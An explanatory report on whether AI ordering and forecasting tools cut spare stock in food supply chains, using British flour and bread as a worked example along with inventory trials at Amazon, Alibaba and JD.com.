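# Whether AI optimization makes food systems more efficient but more fragile

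## What slack in a food system is, and what AI does there

A food system includes the suppliers of seed and fertiliser, farmers, grain traders, millers, bakers, hauliers, wholesalers and shopkeepers who get food from field to plate, and the households that buy it. Companies and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, order stock, plan routes and time harvests. They mostly want to reduce waste, run fewer half-empty lorries and keep less food in warehouses. Some researchers worry that this may also remove the spare stock and transport capacity that keep food on sale when a harvest fails or a port closes.

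Efficiency means delivering the same food at lower cost or with less waste. Resilience is the ability to keep food available and affordable during a shock and to recover afterwards. A shock is an immediate disruption, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The British government's *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* (2024) distinguishes shocks from stresses such as climate change, which strain the food chain over years and make shocks worse. A food system is fragile if a moderate shock tends to cause a disproportionate loss of supply or rise in price. For example, it is fragile if a 3% fall in the harvest raises the price of bread by 30% rather than 3%. Slack is the stocks, spare capacity, alternative suppliers or routes, and trained people that are not needed on a normal day but can be used in a shock.

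Alternative suppliers can keep food available without keeping it affordable. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found in *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) that companies kept food on the shelves through the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the 2025 cyber-attacks on retailers, largely without government help. They could buy from other places, move goods by other routes and sell through other shops. Food prices still rose by 19.2% in the twelve months to March 2023.

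### Who holds the slack behind a loaf of bread

British bread is a convenient example because the millers have published how many days' supply each step of the supply chain keeps. Flour also provides about 20% of the country's food energy, according to a 2017 estimate by nabim, the millers' trade association.

The chain begins with fertiliser. British buyers import it from 60 countries, but they had little slack in phosphate fertiliser in 2023, when they depended on Israel for 62.8% of it. Britain's only maker of ammonium nitrate, a nitrogen fertiliser, stopped producing the necessary ammonia in 2022 and now imports it. Farmers can still get ammonium nitrate, according to the *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024*, but the country no longer has a second way of getting it.

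Wheat is harvested once a year and stored, so the buffer is largest after harvest and shrinks until the next one. American farmers and grain stores held 2.13 billion bushels of wheat on 1 September 2025 and 0.92 billion on 1 June 2026, according to US Department of Agriculture figures published by the exchange company CME Group. Over those months, the farmers' share of these stocks fell from about a third to a fifth. There is therefore much less stored wheat to absorb a shock in May than in October.

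British stocks follow the same pattern. *Record-high imported and low home-grown wheat stocks* (Ruban, 2025) reports that farmers in England and Wales had 651,000 tonnes of home-grown wheat in store at the end of June 2025, weeks before the new harvest. Merchants, ports and co-operatives held another 494,300 tonnes of home-grown and 302,500 tonnes of imported wheat, according to *Cereal stocks*, a series from AHDB, the farmers' levy board. Millers grind a little over 5 million tonnes a year, so the combined stock of roughly 1.4 million tonnes would in theory last them about three months. However, makers of animal feed and alcohol also draw on it, and not all of it would make good bread.

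Governments elsewhere hold much of the world's reserve. Joseph Glauber, an economist at the International Food Policy Research Institute, estimated from 2022/23 figures that countries with public stockholding programmes account for about 65% or more of world wheat stocks. The agricultural economics service farmdoc daily (2026) estimates that China alone holds 49% of the world's grain and oilseed stocks, though figures for Chinese stocks are more uncertain than most. Glauber notes in Food Security Portal's *Assessing tight global wheat stocks and their role in price volatility* that the Chinese government keeps its reserves largely apart from the world market. A British miller therefore could not count on buying from all of the world's wheat stocks, even though they were near record highs in June 2026 (Farmers Weekly, *Feed wheat falls to £178/t amid ample global stocks*).

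Glauber also separates two kinds of private stock. Traders hold discretionary stock in the hope that prices will rise, and sell it when they do. Pipeline stock is the grain that keeps the marketing chain running. Millers are reluctant to part with it in a shortage because their mills would stop without it. By the definition above, pipeline stock is barely slack, since somebody needs it every day.

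For most British bread, the practical alternative to home-grown wheat is wheat imported by ship. Millers normally buy 80–85% of their wheat at home and import the rest, mainly from Canada, Germany, France and the United States, for qualities that British wheat lacks. After several poor harvests, imports passed 3 million tonnes between July 2024 and June 2025, and merchants' stocks of imported wheat reached their highest level for the time of year in almost two decades of records, according to Farmers Weekly's *Grain merchants stockpile record levels of imported wheat* (2025).

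From the mill onward, stocks are measured in days rather than months. *COVID-19*, a 2020 briefing from the millers' association nabim, reported three to five days' grain at mills, one to three days' flour at mills, one to two days' flour at bakeries, and daily deliveries of bread to shops. If lorries stopped bringing wheat, bakers would run out of flour in five to ten days. The briefing listed millers, engineers and drivers as an immediate need, alongside fuel and electricity. Large firms can move staff to cover absences, but small ones often can't.

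A flour mill can run out of ingredients other than wheat. British law requires millers to add calcium carbonate to all flour except wholemeal. The supplier stopped food-grade production at its English quarry, so every British mill now depends on one quarry in France, and some larger mills take a tanker load once or twice a week. Supply hasn't failed so far. If it did, a mill with full silos and a full shift of workers could legally sell only wholemeal flour. Food manufacturers were able to find a substitute when sunflower oil ran short after the invasion of Ukraine. British imports fell from about 300,000 tonnes a year to 241,000 in 2022, and manufacturers rewrote their recipes to use rapeseed oil instead. They now switch between the two oils according to price, so this slack also saves them money in normal times.

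The pandemic also showed that slack in one part of a food system may not relieve a shortage in another. Shops sell only about 4% of British flour, according to GFMT's *UK flour millers working around clock* (2020), and in March 2020 home bakers cleared the shelves. Millers ran their packing lines around the clock and doubled output to between 3.5 and 4 million small bags a week. They estimated in Fab Flour's *Availability of flour in shops* that this was enough for 15% of households to buy one bag a week. According to Donovan's *UK flour milling industry continues to raise itself despite ongoing challenges* (2021), 12 of 50 mills were geared to retail. The country had flour but too few machines to pack it into 1.5 kg bags, so larger wheat stocks would not have helped.

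Very little stock sits between the bakery and the customer. Manufacturers and operators of refrigerated warehouses keep some, but the National Audit Office found that retailers, which rely on continuous restocking, keep little or none on site. Britain's 12,284 supermarkets draw on just 131 distribution centres, according to a count by Professor Tim Lang that Hungry Geographies' *Stockpile now* (2026) quotes from the Guardian. Households are the last place in the chain with any slack. The National Audit Office's *Government must engage more with households, communities and industry* cites a survey in which 66% of respondents had enough non-perishable food that needed no cooking to last about three days.

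Managers deliberately cut stocks at this end of the supply chain, and AI had little to do with it. Holding stock is expensive, so just-in-time delivery lowers costs for companies and, through them, for shoppers. Any effect of AI has to be measured against stocks that were already low.

### What people use AI for along the chain

*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence, Digitalization and Data Governance for Food Security and Nutrition* (2026), a background note by HLPE-FSN, a United Nations expert panel, divides AI into two broad kinds. Specific-purpose AI does one task, such as predicting when a punnet of berries will spoil. Generalist AI means large models that produce text, images or video on request. Most of the proven advances in food come from specific-purpose tools.

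| Step | What people use AI for | An example from HLPE-FSN |
|---|---|---|
| Breeding | Predicting which plants carry useful traits | Selection of wheat, maize and rice for a changing climate |
| Growing | Timing irrigation, fertiliser and spraying | Drones that vary the dose, with reported cuts in pesticide of 46–75% |
| Harvest outlook | Estimating crop area and yield from satellites | National crop maps of Ukraine, Mali and South Africa, about 90% accurate |
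| Storage and trade | Predicting prices, to time sales and storage | Forecasts of Chinese farm futures |
| Processing | Monitoring production and adjusting recipes | Bakeries, dairies, drinks and meat plants |
| Distribution | Choosing routes, depots and stock levels | The World Food Programme's planning tool for aid deliveries |
| Shops and kitchens | Predicting shelf life, running fridges, tracking waste | Refrigeration software that saves energy within safe temperatures |

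Generalist AI is used mainly to talk to people. Farmers in several countries can ask a chatbot questions in their own language, but the projects report user numbers and satisfaction, and not yet any effect on harvests. An LLM agent is a large language model that makes and carries out decisions, such as placing orders, with little human input. HLPE-FSN expects that agents could eventually coordinate logistics and purchasing across a supply chain, but found in June 2026 that "meaningful deployment remains rare".

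Most of the uses in the table, such as spotting leaf disease in photographs, don't affect slack. Price predictions can change how much grain farmers and traders carry from one season to the next, and tools that set stock levels and routes directly affect the amount of spare flour and the number of spare lorries. But the panel had least to offer on these tools. It gave supply-chain optimization three sentences, and its examples for the whole supply chain were three blockchain projects for tracing goods and the World Food Programme's routing tool. Early-warning systems for drought and hunger are much better documented. Tools that exist may also not be widely used. *AI for inclusive and resilient agri-food systems*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes many farming and food projects as stuck at the pilot stage.

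### The claim that efficiency costs resilience

*Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) describes four systemic risks of AI in farming, forestry and fishing. A systemic risk arises from the connections within a complex system, which let trouble in one part spread to others. The four are biased algorithms that harm people poorly represented in the data; unequal access to the benefits; cascading failures and outside attacks; and a trade-off between efficiency and resilience.

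One argument for the trade-off comes from ecology. Managing land to get as much as possible of a few goods tends to weaken everything else the land does. With fewer species there is less natural pest control and pollination, and a drought or a new pest does more damage. AI could speed this up because its designers may put efficiency ahead of redundancy and diversity, and because automation pays best on large farms, which gives owners a reason to make farms larger and more uniform.

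Galaz and colleagues offered this as a warning. They collected data on 1,114 companies that develop such technology and on 186 documents of principles for responsible AI, but none on whether any farm or supply chain had become less resilient. They wrote that AI "could" have this effect, left open whether adopting it simplifies landscapes, and expected an empirical test to be difficult because many things besides technology change how people use land.

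Galaz and colleagues were warning about living systems, and wrote that greater efficiency may well be desirable in engineered ones such as energy and traffic. Flour mills and distribution centres are engineered systems, so the claim that AI makes the food supply fragile by running down stocks goes beyond their argument. Extending the argument this way is reasonable, since a spare day's flour protects a bakery somewhat as a second variety of wheat protects a field, but it needs its own evidence.

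AI can also make crop production both more efficient and more resilient. *AI for inclusive and resilient agri-food systems* treats the two as a single goal and cites drought-tolerant traits that breeders found with AI in sorghum and chickpea, which raise yields by up to 25% in dry seasons. Farmers therefore get more food from the same land when a shock makes food scarce.

Slack in a food system can be stocks, spare capacity, suppliers or people. The claim that AI makes the system more fragile holds only if AI reduces this slack, the slack would have absorbed shocks, and nothing AI adds makes up for the loss. These conditions can differ by company and by shock, so the claim may well hold at a bakery and fail at a grain port.

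Suppose a bakery lets software set its flour orders, and its stock falls from two days' use to one. The software is to blame only if the stock would otherwise have stayed at two days, which is uncertain because managers were cutting stock long before they had AI. Software can also increase stock. If the bakery enters a high enough cost for running out, the program will order more flour than the manager did.

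The missing day of stock would have covered a broken-down lorry but done almost nothing in a month-long strike. In the spring of 2020, extra flour in bulk silos would not have put more small bags on shelves, because the packing lines were already running at full capacity.

The bakery may also have gained something, such as a better forecast of Saturday's sales, an earlier alert that a harvest is failing or a quicker search for another mill. These gains count against the claim that AI makes food systems more fragile if they prevent as much shortage as the second day of flour would have. But the software can also fail, and a bakery whose staff no longer know how to order by telephone will need that extra flour most when its computers are down.

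## How an optimizing system decides how much stock to hold

If a shopkeeper orders too little bread for the next day, some customers leave without any, and if she orders too much, she throws some away. An optimizing system, meaning software that chooses orders, routes or prices to minimize a stated cost or maximize a stated gain, has to solve the same problem when it orders stock. Economists worked out the basic solution long before AI. Francis Edgeworth used a version of it in 1888 to calculate how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals.

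### The newsvendor rule

The modern version is called the newsvendor model, after a street seller who buys newspapers in the morning and can't sell them the next day. The seller's underage cost is the profit lost on each missed sale, which is the selling price minus the purchase price. The overage cost is the loss on each unsold copy, which is the purchase price minus whatever the seller can still get for it.

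MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a set of notes for a supply chain course, derives the rule one unit at a time. An extra unit is worth ordering if the chance of selling it, times the underage cost, is at least the chance of not selling it, times the overage cost. The seller should therefore keep adding units until the probability that the order covers demand reaches

underage cost ÷ (underage cost + overage cost).

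This fraction is the critical ratio. In the MIT notes, a gift shop buys Christmas ornaments at $55, sells them at $80 and clears any leftovers at $40. The underage cost is $25 and the overage cost is $15, so the ratio is 25/40, or 0.625. There is a 45% chance that customers will want six ornaments or fewer and a 75% chance that they will want seven or fewer. The shop should order seven, the smallest number with at least a 62.5% chance of covering demand. Its expected profit is then $149, compared with $142 for six and $144 for eight.

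The ratio varies widely between foods. Tinned food and nuts keep well, so unsold stock costs the shop little and the ratio is close to 1. *Newsvendor Problem* (2019), by the online clothing retailer Stitch Fix, puts strawberries at the other extreme. Their ratio may be below 0.5, so the shop should plan to sell out.

If demand follows a bell curve, the best order is

expected demand + z × forecast error.

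Forecast error is the standard deviation of the forecast's mistakes, roughly the size of a typical miss. z depends only on the critical ratio. It is 1.645 for a ratio of 0.95, zero for a ratio of 0.5, and negative below that. A better forecast reduces the error but does not change z, so the best order moves closer to expected demand. Stock falls if the order was above expected demand and rises if it was below.

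### One shop before and after a better forecast

Flour keeps for months, so a shop can sell tomorrow what it doesn't sell today, but it has to cover several days at once. Safety stock is stock held above expected demand to cover forecast errors and late deliveries. Amazon Business, Amazon's service for company buyers, gives the standard formula as z times the standard deviation of demand times the square root of the lead time. ASCM's *Safety Stock*, from an association of supply chain managers, recommends using the standard deviation of forecast error if the company orders from a forecast:

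safety stock = z × forecast error × √(days to cover).

The days to cover run from one ordering decision until the goods from the next one arrive. The formula has a square root because errors on different days partly cancel, so the typical error over four days is twice the error over one day, not four times.

Managers often choose z by setting a service level, the share of order cycles in which the shop doesn't run out. ASCM gives 90–98% as the usual range. Safety stock rises steeply towards the top of that range. A shop that moves from 90% to 98% has to raise z from 1.28 to 2.05, so it needs 60% more safety stock.

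Suppose a shop sells 1,000 bags of flour a day. Its daily forecast error is 200 bags, it has four days to cover, and it wants a 95% service level, so z is 1.645. Its safety stock is 1.645 × 200 × √4, or 658 bags. If an AI forecasting tool cuts the error by 30%, to 140 bags, the safety stock falls to 461 bags.

Under normal conditions, the tool is an improvement. The shop still runs out in 5% of order cycles, but it is then short by an average of about 117 bags instead of 167. It also has 197 fewer bags to pay for and store.

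The shop also has working stock, which is what it expects to sell before the next delivery. With daily deliveries, this averages half a day's sales, or 500 bags. If deliveries stop for three days, customers want 3,000 bags. Without the tool, the shop has 1,158 bags and is 1,842 short. With the tool, it has 961 and is 2,039 short, a shortfall about 11% larger.

| Length of the stop | Bags short, old forecast | Bags short, AI forecast | Increase |
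|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 39 | from none |
| 1½ days | 342 | 539 | 58% |
| 3 days | 1,842 | 2,039 | 11% |
| 7 days | 5,842 | 6,039 | 3% |

The loss is modest because the shop was never prepared for a three-day stop. Its old safety stock covered about two-thirds of a day's sales, and the AI tool cut that by a fifth of a day's sales. The cut matters most for stops of about a day, which the old stock could just cover. In a week-long stop, nearly all of the shortage would have happened even with the old stock.

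The effect is larger for products with erratic sales. If the shop sells 100 bags of rye flour a day with a forecast error of 100, the same 30% improvement cuts safety stock from 329 bags to 230, a reduction of about a day's sales. The old stock would have lasted through a three-day stop in deliveries, but the new stock would run out on the third day.

The shortage is also larger if the software shortens the time the stock must cover. If the shop can order two days ahead rather than four, its safety stock of ordinary flour falls to 326 bags, and a three-day stoppage leaves customers short of 2,174 bags, 18% more than at the start. If a depot, a bakery and a mill all make similar cuts, a stoppage at the mill uses up three reduced buffers, one after another.

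Safety stock is likely to fall most where software replaces a habit. ASCM mentions a rule of thumb that safety stock should last two weeks, which for this shop would be 14,000 bags. Replacing this rule with the formula, using a spreadsheet and the old forecast, would remove 13,342 of them. The AI forecast would remove only 197 more, so most of the reduction would come from starting to optimize rather than from a better forecast. Habit can also leave stock too low. People in laboratory experiments tend to order too close to expected demand, so for a product with a high critical ratio, software that replaced such a person would increase stock.

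Late deliveries reduce the benefit of the AI tool. If delivery times typically vary by half a day, the shop needs about 823 bags to cover that variation alone, however good its sales forecast. ASCM combines this stock with the stock needed for forecast errors by squaring the two amounts, adding them and taking the square root, because long delays and high demand are unlikely to coincide if they have separate causes. The shop then needs 1,053 bags with the old forecast and 943 with the new one, a cut of 10% instead of 30%.

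But a single shock, such as a port closure, can delay deliveries and send customers out to stock up at the same time. When the causes are linked like this, ASCM advises adding the two amounts in full, which gives about 1,480 bags with the old forecast. A company that uses the formula for separate causes will be short of stock in this situation.

Delays also don't always follow a bell curve. *Determining Safety Stock in the Presence of Stochastic Lead Time and Demand* gives examples in which the standard formula misses its target badly. Suppose that deliveries to the flour shop take four days nine times out of ten and seven days the tenth time. To limit shortages to 5% of order cycles, the formula gives a safety stock of about 1,630 bags on top of expected sales, or 5,930 bags in total. Customers want about 7,000 bags in seven days, so the shop runs out almost every time a delivery is late,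 in nearly 10% of cycles.

Some companies replace part of their safety stock with plans for urgent delivery. ASCM calculates that a company can cut safety stock by about 38% if it lowers its service level from 98% to 90% and arranges urgent deliveries for the 8% of cycles that stock no longer covers. In one case, a company kept small stocks of an expensive, light product overseas and met peaks in demand by air freight. This approach replaces spare stock with spare transport, so it works only while aircraft or lorries are available.

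### When a better forecast raises stock

Fresh food with a thin margin gives the opposite result. Suppose the shop buys punnets of strawberries at £1.60, sells them at £2 and throws away any that are left. Each missed sale costs it 40p and each unsold punnet £1.60, so the critical ratio is 0.2 and z is −0.84. If the shop expects to sell 1,000 punnets with a forecast error of 200, its best order is 832. If AI cuts the error to 140, its best order rises to 882.

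With the better forecast, the shop turns away 133 customers on an average day instead of 191 and throws away 16 punnets instead of 22. It can order more because it is less likely to be left with many unsold punnets.

This result depends on how much future trade the manager thinks the shop loses when a customer finds the shelf empty. If the manager puts that loss at £1.20 per customer, the underage cost rises to £1.60, the ratio reaches 0.5, and the forecast's accuracy no longer affects the order. If the loss is higher, a better forecast reduces stock, as it does with flour. Many supermarkets dislike empty shelves enough to put the loss above £1.20, so AI does not necessarily raise stocks of all fresh food.

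The extra strawberries would also help little in a supply shock. Fifty punnets are a twentieth of a day's sales, and they would spoil within days. AI is most likely to cut stocks of flour, tins and other foods that keep, which are also the most useful to have when deliveries stop.

### Learning to order by replaying the past

The newsvendor rule and the safety-stock formula require a forecast first and then a calculation. Reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, can combine the two steps. The software tries an action, receives a score, and changes its behaviour to raise the score. Trying out bad orders in real shops would be expensive, so companies train the software in a simulator.

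In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) describe how they used Amazon's records to build a system that decides how much stock to order. They assumed that customers' demand and competitors' prices did not depend on how much Amazon ordered, so they could replay a past week with a different order and calculate the result. Sales records understate demand when a product is out of stock, so the researchers estimated it from the number of people who viewed the product's web page. If 5% of visitors normally buy, 200 visits during a stockout count as ten missed sales.

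During training, a neural network, which is a large adjustable formula, takes in recent demand, approaching holidays, prices, the stock on hand and the orders on their way, and outputs an order quantity. The simulator adds deliveries to the stock, subtracts sales and moves on to the next week, keeping a running total of revenue minus purchase costs. Because each step is simple arithmetic, the researchers can calculate how a small change in any part of the network would have changed the total. They adjust the network to increase the total and repeat the process across many products.

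Madeka and colleagues trained a neural network on the first 104 weeks of records for 80,000 products and tested it on the last 19. The network earned 79% of the profit that a buyer with perfect foresight would have made, compared with 65% for a version of the newsvendor rule.

A neural network may set stock levels by much the same logic as the newsvendor rule. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues trained one on 40,000 invented products (*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, 2025). It received each product's prices and costs and the last 32 periods of demand, but not the newsvendor rule or the shape of the demand curve. In the simplest setting, where the rule is known to be the best policy, the network came within 0.5% of the best possible profit on 100,000 new products. It had learned to buy up to roughly the level set by the critical ratio and to order one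 unit less for every unit already in stock. A network trained for profit will therefore cut safety stock when uncertainty falls, as the formula does, even if it is never given the formula.

Until recently, few companies relied on this method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as limited to benchmark tests, in which the software often did worse than specialized rules and needed expensive tuning. The survey overlooks a live trial at Amazon in 2022, but large-scale use is new. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepStock* that since at least October 2025 a single network has set orders for every product that the Chinese company Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. They made this workable by using an old idea from stock control. The network chooses a target for total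 stock, and the software orders enough to reach it.

### Why a rare shock gets no weight

A rare shock is a disruption too infrequent to appear, or to count for much, in the data a system learns from. In *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*, Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023) train an ordering policy to minimize its average cost across past scenarios. A disaster that occurs in one scenario in a thousand gets a thousandth of the weight in that average. If no scenario contains a disaster, any stock that would be useful only in a disaster adds to the average cost without reducing it elsewhere.

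Their test shows how a shock can drop out of the data. They used sales records from Corporación Favorita, one of Ecuador's largest grocers, and left out everything from mid-April 2016 onward because a major earthquake might have distorted sales. They also removed all perishables, and products that had no sales in at least 10% of weeks, since these had probably been out of stock. This made sense for comparing ordering methods under ordinary changes in demand. But a grocer that cleaned its data the same way before using the software would have a system trained without any sales data from after an earthquake.

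Even when nobody deletes past shocks from the training data, the records are often too short to include them. Madeka and colleagues had data from April 2017 to August 2019, so their network could not have learned from the pandemic. Alibaba aims to retrain its network about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. A shock that happens once in five years on average has about a one in three chance of falling within a two-year window, but only about a one in twenty chance of falling within a 90-day window. Short windows help the software keep up with changing tastes, but past shocks also drop out of its training data sooner.

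A delivery failure may not affect the system's training even if it happens during the training window. Alibaba's simulator replays past demand, but every simulated order arrives after a fixed number of days. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the network may keep too little stock if real delivery times are highly random. They found the simplification worthwhile because it made training easier and the system performed well in use. That performance is good evidence about ordinary delays but little evidence about a month-long port closure.

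Amazon's first simulator allowed for variable delivery times but assumed that suppliers always sent the full order. Madeka and colleagues warned that this could make their comparisons misleading, since a policy that bought more might do better in reality just because it had a buffer when suppliers fell short.

Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, then tested the effect of a more realistic simulator. They trained a model of deliveries on purchase orders for 250,000 products, including orders that arrived in several shipments or only in part. A network trained with this model placed larger orders than one trained on full deliveries, especially for products whose suppliers often fell short. In simulation, its profit was 18% above that of the standard stock rule, while the other network's was 10% above. The test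 favoured the first network because it used the same model of deliveries as that network's training. But the larger orders show that the amount of stock depends on which failures the designers put into the simulator. In the company's live trials, stock fell with the simpler simulator and rose with the fuller one.

A system that accounts for a rare shock may still hold too little stock to cover it. In tests on past data, Xie and colleagues treated a one-percentage-point fall in the share of days ending out of stock as worth about as much as holding two fewer days of stock. By that measure, three extra days of stock are worth holding only if they prevent stockouts on more than 1.5% of days, so a three-day supply interruption would have to happen about every 200 days to justify them. A system with perfect knowledge of an interruption that happens once in five years would therefore still not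 hold the stock to cover it, unless someone raised the penalty for running out or set a minimum stock level.

Past data may also lack evidence about slack that a company never had. Replaying old demand works well for deciding how much to order, but less well for deciding where to put it. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) points out that if a company has always kept a product in one place, its records contain no examples of that stock spread across warehouses, so a model trained on them may predict the results badly. The same problem would arise for a grocer that had only ever had one supplier and wanted to know how much a second would help in a strike.

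None of these gaps is unique to AI. The safety-stock formula also uses forecast errors from ordinary weeks, and a 95% service level treats running out for an hour the same as running out for a month. But a manager who remembers an earthquake can keep extra flour without data to justify it. If software places the orders and nobody reviews them, the manager's memory has no effect on the stock.

Researchers can deliberately include shocks in training. According to Xie and colleagues, Alibaba's earlier reinforcement learning mainly dealt with suppliers who could not fill orders during the pandemic. *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (2026) modifies a standard test problem in which a buyer chooses between a cheap supplier that delivers after four periods and a more expensive one that delivers at once. In the modified version,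 high or low demand tends to persist from one period to the next, and supply can be interrupted. The training data mix several levels of disruption risk, and the software isn't told which level applies. For a real grocer, somebody would have to choose those levels, because a few years of sales records cannot show how often a port closes for a month.

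## What happened to inventories when companies used AI

Amazon, Alibaba and the Chinese online retailer JD.com have let AI place real orders and published what happened to their stock. These trials are better evidence than a simulation because they involve real suppliers, who deliver late, and real customers, who change their minds. However, only JD.com's trial was about food, and at all three companies the AI replaced older software rather than people. The results therefore show the effect of switching to a better optimizing system, but a company may cut its stock far more when it first replaces a rule of thumb with a formula.

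### Amazon's stock fell, then rose

Madeka and colleagues tested their network for 26 weeks on 10,000 products, which they split at random into two groups. The network set the orders for one group, and Amazon's existing system, which followed a newsvendor rule, set them for the other. The network's group held about 12% less stock, give or take six percentage points. The difference in revenue was not statistically significant, but the researchers gave no margin of error for it, so a small loss is possible.

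Andaz and colleagues later estimated the fall in the same trial at 15.2%, which is within that margin, and added two more randomized trials. Each covered thousands of products in Amazon's American store over several months and again used the existing system as the comparison.

| Deliveries assumed in training | Stock | Units ordered | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always complete (the 26-week trial) | −15.2% | +31.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
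| Sometimes partial or split | +11.1% | −7.2% | +3.4% | +3.5% |
| Sometimes partial or split, with stock meant to stay about level | +3.3% | no clear change | +1.8% | +2.7% |

Stock fell only with the network trained on full deliveries. For the last trial, the researchers picked a version that had held about as much stock as Amazon's existing system in tests on past data, but in use it held 3.3% more. Sales also rose, so the increases are smaller when measured in days of sales, at roughly 7% and 1.5%.

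The network that held the most extra stock also increased profit the most. Amazon's existing system had apparently been holding too little stock given how unreliable its suppliers were, and a system built only to increase profit corrected this.

During the 26-week trial, the network ordered 31% more units, yet sales stayed flat and stock fell. Goods that arrive must be sold or stored, so suppliers probably failed to deliver much of what the network ordered. When Andaz and colleagues replayed the trial in the simulator with realistic deliveries, the fall in stock matched the real one within the margin of error. Part of the 15% cut in stock may therefore have been accidental, because the network's orders relied on goods that were never delivered.

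### Alibaba's stock fell by a day or two

Alibaba measures its stock by turnover time, the average number of days a unit waits before someone buys it. In April 2025 it let its network order all of its imported products and 87% of its domestic ones. This left hardly any products for comparison, so the company simulated what its old software would have ordered, given that month's delivery times. By this estimate, Xie and colleagues report, the network cut turnover time by one day for imports and two days for domestic products. The share of days ending out of stock did not noticeably change.

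Turnover time fell by four days for the best-selling domestic products, but by only about 0.6 days for the slowest-selling. If a grocer's network behaved the same way, it would cut stocks of everyday staples the most.

Alibaba estimated that it held 350 million yuan less stock, or 7% of an assumed total of 5 billion, and that this saved 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. Keeping those goods as a reserve would therefore have cost about that much, plus storage and spoilage.

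Xie and colleagues also give two larger but less reliable figures. In a July 2024 pilot, turnover time fell by 9.5 days compared with other imports. Alibaba had deliberately picked products whose stock was badly managed, so they had the most room to improve. Turnover time for imports also fell by 20% between July–August 2024 and July–August 2025. The researchers chose those months because they have no big promotions, but they did not account for anything else that changed between the two years. They also relied on the company's word, rather than their own measurements, that stockouts did not get noticeably worse.

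### JD.com's snacks

*ORPR* (2025) describes the only one of these trials that involved food. From 1 to 30 September 2025, a neural network set JD.com's orders for 331 kinds of meat snacks, egg snacks, cakes and pastries. Managers chose the products, favouring those for which staff rarely changed the automatic orders. The researchers matched them with similar snacks that JD.com's usual software continued to order.

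The network's snacks had 5.27 fewer days of stock than the others, and the share of days they were available was 2.29% higher. Some of that gap might have existed before the trial, so the researchers also compared how much each group had changed since September 2024. By that measure, the network cut stock by 4.07 days and raised availability by 0.47%. Holding costs for the network's snacks rose by 3.7%, which left them about 15% lower than if they had risen by 22%, as they did for the other snacks.

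Four days is a much larger cut than the flour shop's, where a better forecast reduced stock by only a fifth of a day's sales. If deliveries had stopped, JD.com would have run out of these snacks about four days sooner. But the software's true effect may be smaller. In tests on past records of more than 5,000 snack products, the network reduced stock by only 1.73 days compared with JD.com's usual software. The managers' choice of products, or something about that September, may explain some of the gap between the two results.

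The trial also suggests that smaller grocers could adopt such a system, because training it took at most eight hours on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI.

The network could build up too little stock before rare peaks in demand. It did so in tests on data from a major sales promotion, because ordinary days make up most of its training data. After further training on a small set of decisions by expert buyers, it held about 0.4 days more stock, and the cost of running out was 17.6% lower than with JD.com's usual software, compared with 14% lower before. Software can thus learn from managers' experience if someone collects their decisions. But the buyers knew the date of the promotion and had experience of others like it, and few companies could assemble a similar set of decisions for a month-long port closure.

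### What grocers with shops report

Supermarkets publish much less than online retailers. The Belgian chain Delhaize uses AI forecasts from the software company SymphonyAI for 600 affiliated stores and five distribution centres, according to Perry in *Delhaize Boosts Grocery Forecast Accuracy with SymphonyAI Replenishment Platform*. Forecast accuracy in the stores rose by about five percentage points on average. Delhaize says its distribution centres waste less food and need less safety stock, with no decline in service to the stores.

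Perry's article does not include a figure for how much stock fell. If forecast accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, the typical error shrank by a quarter, and the safety-stock formula would cut safety stock by a quarter too. This is only a rough estimate. All the claims come from Delhaize and SymphonyAI, which sells the software, and there was no comparison group.

About 20% of Delhaize's distribution centres' orders go out without anyone checking them, and the company wants to raise this to 50%. Staff change about one in ten of the dry food orders they check and one in five of the fresh food orders. Fewer checks would mean fewer chances for someone who has heard about a coming strike to order more.

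In the United States, Food Trade News' *The Real AI Story in Grocery Is Happening in Forecasting* covers Walmart, Kroger and two chains in the north-east. It reports that retailers using AI forecasting typically have 1 to 2 percentage points more of their products on the shelf and less excess stock. These numbers come from industry analyses and from software sellers' accounts of their own customers. The article gives no stock figures for any of the four companies.

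One of its examples shows how a grocer can lose spare stock that nobody planned to have. After a big promotion on pasta, older systems often ordered too much, and the surplus sat in shops' back rooms. Newer systems better distinguish people who want more pasta from people who want cheap pasta, so less is left over. Pasta keeps for a long time, so the surplus, though wasteful for the shop, would have been useful in a shortage.

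### No fall in the official figures

Government statistics for 2025 don't show the drop in U.S. grocers' stocks that large-scale cuts by AI should cause. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Retail Inventories/Sales Ratio* for food and beverage stores divides their end-of-month stock by that month's sales. It was 0.74 in June 2025 and 0.75 from July to October, or about 23 days of sales. The ratio had risen by 2.74% in the year to May 2025, according to *Retail Inventories/Sales Ratio* on FRED Trends, a site that republishes the data.

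In April 2026 these stores held $68.9 billion of stock, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Retail Inventories*, and the Bureau put their sales at $85.6 billion, a stock-to-sales ratio of about 0.80. The two figures come from different releases and the Bureau revises its past data, so the rise may not be real, but there is no sign of a fall.

The longer record doesn't show one either. In the inflation-adjusted national accounts that DBnomics' *NIPA T50806B* republishes, the stocks of food and beverage stores grew 43%, from a series low of $43 billion at the end of 1996 to a series high of $61 billion in mid-2025. The American population grew by a little over a quarter in that time, so stock per person rose. Over the same period, stocks at American businesses outside farming fell from 2.33 months of sales to 2.07. Farm stocks of crops and livestock fell by 35%, but ordering software is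 an unlikely cause, since it sets stocks in warehouses and shops.

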